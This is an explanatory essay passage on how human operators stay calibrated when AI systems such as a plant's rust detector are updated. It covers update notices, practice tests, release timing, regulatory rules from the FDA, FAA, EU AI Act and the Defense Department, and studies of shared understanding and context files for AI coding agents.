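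The judgement also goes wrong when the person making it doesn't know what operators rely on. The engineers may dismiss a change in the order of the marks on the screen, even though one operator always works through them from the top down. Showing a few operators the disagreements before release would catch some of these cases. Operators can't describe all their habits, though, so someone should also watch them work with the new version.

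### Telling the operator

Two notices could describe the same update. One reads "Version F: accuracy up from 80 to 85 per cent". The other reads "From Monday, version F misses rust on some dry flanges in shadow. Order a second pass for those, and keep checking wet flanges." The first is true but could make the operator less careful. From the second, she learns which habit to change and which to keep.

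The plant can write the better notice only if it knows where the new version fails. Sometimes nobody can name anything the new mistakes have in common. The plant should then give her several examples in the notice and tell her to check a larger share of dry flanges until the inspectors know more.

Clicking "I have read this", like saying "roger" on the radio, confirms only that the operator received the message. After a year of weekly notices that rarely affected her work, she may click without reading. Notices also accumulate while operators are away, and a later one may reverse an earlier one. An operator returning from three weeks' leave therefore needs a single summary of how the current version differs from the one she knew.

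### Practising and confirming

Practice sessions can give an operator the kind of immediate feedback that helped the workers in Bansal and colleagues' game recover from a bad update. She looks at a picture whose true condition is already confirmed, predicts whether the detector will get it right, and then sees the answer.

She learns most from pictures on which the old and new versions of the detector disagree, but a session of only these would give her a false idea of how often it fails. The trainer should mix in ordinary pictures and tell her how common each kind is. Practice also fails when the simulator no longer matches the real system, because she then learns how to work with a system she no longer operates.

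The choice of pictures matters even more in a test. Both versions are right on 740 of the 1,000 pictures and both are wrong on 90, so an operator who knows the old detector perfectly and the new one not at all will correctly predict 83 per cent of the new detector's results. On a test of ten random pictures with a pass mark of eight, she has about a 77 per cent chance of passing. On the 170 pictures where the versions disagree, she would get every answer wrong.

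A test should therefore include enough of these pictures and score them separately. It still needs ordinary pictures, because she could get all the disagreements right by simply reversing her old predictions. Even a good score shows only that she can predict the detector when she has time and nothing else to do. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied handled routine flying well despite gaps in their knowledge, so the plant should also watch what she does on a busy shift.

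### Freezing the system between releases

With weekly retraining, the plant would have to go through these steps 52 times a year. It could instead freeze the detector in service, let a copy learn in the background, and release the accumulated changes in batches. But operators would then keep using the old detector while a better one goes unused.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let *T* be the number of weeks between releases. Suppose each week of learning removes *b* mistakes a week, and each release causes *R* extra mistakes while operators relearn. The detector in service is on average *T*/2 weeks behind, so waiting costs *bT*/2 mistakes a week and relearning costs *R*/*T*. The total is lowest when

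*T* = √(2*R*/*b*).

With *b* = 0.5 and *R* = 36, that is 12 weeks.

| Weeks between releases | Weekly mistakes from waiting | Weekly mistakes from relearning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 36 | 36.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 52 | 13 | 0.7 | 13.7 |

The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that a large release causes no more relearning than a small one. If relearning grew in proportion to the size of the change, batching would save no relearning and the plant might as well release every week. Relearning probably grows with the size of the update but less than proportionally, because a bigger update gives people more to learn, but a notice, a practice session and a test take time whatever its size. The plant could estimate *R* by counting mistakes in the weeks after each release.

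A dangerous fault shouldn't wait for the next batch. Freezing also doesn't protect the operator from changes in the surroundings, so the inspectors still have to check samples of new pictures.

### What regulators require when a system changes

Medical device makers can agree changes with the regulator in advance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. These plans are optional and can cover both changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning".

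Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports one of the agency's examples, intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. Suppose the alarm sounds 100 times a week before retraining, ten of them for real emergencies, and 40 times a week afterwards, still with ten for real emergencies. The chance that an alarm is real rises from 10 to 25 per cent. A nurse who had learned to finish what she was doing before responding should now respond faster, but she can't tell that from the alarm's sound.

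The label should tell her that the device has such a plan and that its performance may change. This warning is useful, but it doesn't tell her what to do differently. The law also lets the FDA require labelling for safe use as the device changes. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) adds that a plan must address how the maker updates devices and trains end users. So the duty can extend to training users, but the tests that decide whether a change may go ahead mainly cover the device.

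Aviation regulators distinguish AI systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in use. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls AI that stays fixed in operation "learned" and AI that adapts in operation "learning". The FAA thinks a designer can establish the safety of learned AI during design and validation, and then monitor it in service. Learning AI is harder to assure because it may adapt "in a manner that degrades performance", according to the FAA, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, made a similar distinction in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which covers models frozen at approval and leaves learning in operation for later.

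The FAA also wants pilots to understand the automation's modes, normal operation and malfunctions well, and it warns designers against describing AI as if it were human. A pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague may expect it to fail the way a colleague would. But its roadmap is a plan for developing methods, not a set of rules. The duty to train pilots comes from older regulations that apply to all cockpit automation.

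UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to track software versions and to assess whether an update affects any system that the authorities have approved. For over-the-air updates, the maker must be able to tell the user beforehand what the update is for and how it changes the car's functions, and afterwards whether it succeeded and what has changed in the manual. The regulation does not require anyone to check that the user read this information, and the person who accepts an update may lend the car to someone who never saw it.

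The EU AI Act goes further on paper. Instructions for a high-risk system must describe any changes that its provider planned before the first assessment. The system's design must enable its human overseers to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output and resist relying on it too readily. Organisations that use it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers still understand a system after an update, and changes planned in advance don't count as the kind of "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment.

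The Act also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk that biased output shapes the data those systems later learn from. The gas plant has this problem. Once the detector stops marking light rust, inspectors see fewer rusty flanges in their review queue and have fewer chances to correct the detector. These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own laws.

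The US defence rules are the most explicit about operators. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must also review their training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a system must be tested again if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. The 2012 edition of the directive already required software tests to look for new operating states and new transitions between them, a check similar to the one Degani and Heymann developed for cockpits.

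Firlej and Taeihagh (*Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, 2020) read the 2012 edition as relying mainly on indirect control, meaning confidence in how the system performs. Direct control returns when a weapon can't complete an engagement as the operator intended, because it must then ask for further input or stop. They quote a US delegation's remark that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each recommended strike exercises little judgement. Her reflexive approval would still count as control under a rule that requires only approval, so her judgement depends more on the duty to keep her trained.

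This text may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the terms for different kinds of autonomous weapon, so the people who revise the directive also have to settle its vocabulary.

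### Who has to be recertified

*Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a workshop series that the engineer Ufuk Topcu chaired, asks when an update requires recertifying the system, its operators or their combination, and when operators need retraining, but leaves both questions open. Existing rules cover when to recertify the system more fully than when to recertify or retrain its operators.

| Rules | When the system needs new approval or tests | When the operator needs retraining |
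|---|---|---|
| FDA | After a significant change outside the authorised plan | When the plan or the label provides for it |
| Aviation | When a change to the approved design affects safety | When the regulator finds that pilots need to know or do something new |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | When an update affects an approved system | No requirement |
| EU AI Act | After a substantial modification that the provider had not planned | No fixed point, but overseers must be competent |
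| US defence directive | When operating states change | As periodic reviews of training require |

Aviation has the most developed method for deciding on retraining. When an airliner comes in a new variant, the FAA grades how much it differs for pilots on a scale from A to E. At level A, pilots can read about the differences on their own. Level B requires guided lessons, for example on a computer, and the higher levels require practice on increasingly realistic equipment, up to a full simulator or the aircraft itself. The grade depends on what pilots have to learn, so a large change in the machinery may need little training if it makes no difference in the cockpit.

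The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can fail when the maker doesn't fully inform the people who grade the differences. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots, and left it out of their manual. The FAA graded the differences from the previous 737 at level B, so pilots could qualify without a simulator. The FAA group that set this grade didn't know how widely the software could act, because Boeing had extended its role during development without telling the group. After two crashes killed 346 people, the FAA required simulator training in 2020 before pilots could fly the aircraft again.

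*Assured Autonomy* also rightly raises the question of how the detector and operator perform in combination. The plant's new detector and its operator could each pass a separate test and still let the 60 new mistakes through when working together. Only a test of this operator's habits with this detector would reveal the problem.

The plant could use the following rules for the drones. They base retraining on what the operator has to predict or decide, regardless of how many lines of code changed.

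| Update | System | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The console's maps load faster | Test that nothing else has changed | Nothing |
| The battery threshold rises, and the console uses the new value | Test the software and the console together | Read a notice |
| The detector fails on different flanges | Test on reference pictures | Practise and pass a prediction test |
| "Resume" does something new in strong wind | Repeat the joint run | Retrain, then work a trial shift with the new software |

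An operator may also need to requalify even when the system hasn't changed, for example after a long absence or when the plant gives her a new task. Sometimes the plant should reject an update and keep the old version, for example when retraining 30 operators would cost more than a small gain in accuracy is worth.

*Assured Autonomy* recommends that engineers treat verification done before a system enters service as provisional, and keep checking afterward that their assumptions still hold. At the plant, one of these assumptions is that the operator knows where the detector fails, so engineers should recheck that too.

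### Long-running work with AI agents

The cycle can also start without a change in the machine. In long projects with AI agents built on language models, shared understanding can go out of date because the team's aims change and nobody updates the files that record them.

*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, describes a cycle in which people and agents build a basis for joint work, act on it, diverge in their understanding, and rebuild it. The idea draws on earlier research and three settings.

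| Setting | What went stale or missing | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|
| A science team working with biological data (four participants) | The reasons for decisions, which often didn't reach the shared files or the agents | Sessions in which an agent asked questions one at a time and the team answered together |
| A machine learning research team (seven participants) | Each member's idea of what a shared objective meant | Regular planning and review meetings |
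| The researchers' own shared store of files | Written goals and specifications | Almost nothing, though labels on AI-written text kept it from slipping in unnoticed |

When the agent asked the science team a question, three people gave three different answers. They had been working from the same files without noticing that they disagreed. They reached a common view by talking it through around the keyboard, but only part of that discussion went into the record. When one specialist handed an analysis to another, the code showed what the agent had done but often not why.

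The machine learning team rebuilt its shared understanding at meetings, and members' interpretations diverged between meetings. Members said agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow. Meetings that had been frequent enough to keep up with human output were now too infrequent.

The researchers' agents consulted written goals and specifications first, even though the team's thinking had often moved on in discussion. Their files also held transcripts of 186 meetings, which might have contained the newer thinking, but nobody could easily tell what an agent had taken into account. A written goal can therefore do harm if it is easy for a machine to read and nobody is responsible for revising it.

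Lindley and colleagues recommend recording a document's status along with its content, such as whether a goal is still current or a plan has been replaced. When people disagree about the status, a system should show the disagreement instead of silently recording only one view. At the gas plant, the instruction "ignore light surface rust" could include a date, the name of the inspector who decided it, his reason, and a note that the night shift objects.

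Checking the status of every document before every action would take too long. One proposal is to concentrate on "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a document of uncertain status and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people. A shift handover is one example. Before the drone operator goes home, she and her relief could review only the few log entries he will act on that night.

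The evidence for this framework is qualitative. Lindley and colleagues used interviews, observation, surveys and their own working records, and AI helped analyse the material from the two teams. The groups were small, one of them was the research group itself, and all three did office or laboratory work with software agents. The framework's account of what goes stale is believable because three rather different groups had similar trouble, but its recommended repairs are still proposals, since nobody has yet tested whether teams that follow the framework make fewer mistakes.

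### Do context files help agents?

Context files are a common way to keep agents informed. A context file is a document of background and instructions that an agent receives at the start of each task, and software teams often write one for their coding agents. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. Four coding agents tried to fix faults and add features in existing programs, with and without a context file. Language models wrote some of the files, and the programs' developers wrote the others.

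| Context file | Tasks | Change in success rate | *p*-value | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 300 from popular programs | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Written by a model | 138 from lesser-known programs | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | The same 138 | +2.4% | 0.21 | +19% |

None of the changes in success differs clearly from chance. The paper gives 19 per cent as the largest increase in cost from developers' files, but by its own list of costs that is roughly the average, and one agent's cost rose by about 42 per cent. Developers' files did significantly better than model-written ones, so a team that wants a context file is probably better off writing it itself.

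The agents did follow their instructions. They used a particular installation tool 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the extra cost. Many of the files included overviews of the program, but these didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

The result has limits that matter for shared understanding. All the tasks used Python, which models know well. Each agent tried each task only once, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of several points from developers' files. For the lesser-known programs, a model also rewrote every task as a clear, detailed description. An agent with such a description needs less of the background that Lindley and colleagues' science team kept losing. The experiment also didn't measure whether the files helped people understand the agents,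 or what happens when a file is out of date.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compares giving an agent a whole context file with letting it look up only the parts it needs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* counts that study and one by Gloaguen and colleagues as null or conflicting evidence, and advises teams to measure context files and maintain them as carefully as software settings. The guide's examples include a document that gave three different totals for the same collection.

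If the gas plant uses an agent to write its handover notes, the context file should contain only what the agent couldn't find elsewhere, such as the rule to write "no mark" and never "clear". Someone should own the file and date each line. The plant can test a line by running the agent on a set of old shifts with and without it and comparing the notes. If the notes are just as good without the line, it can stay out, and nobody will have to keep it up to date.
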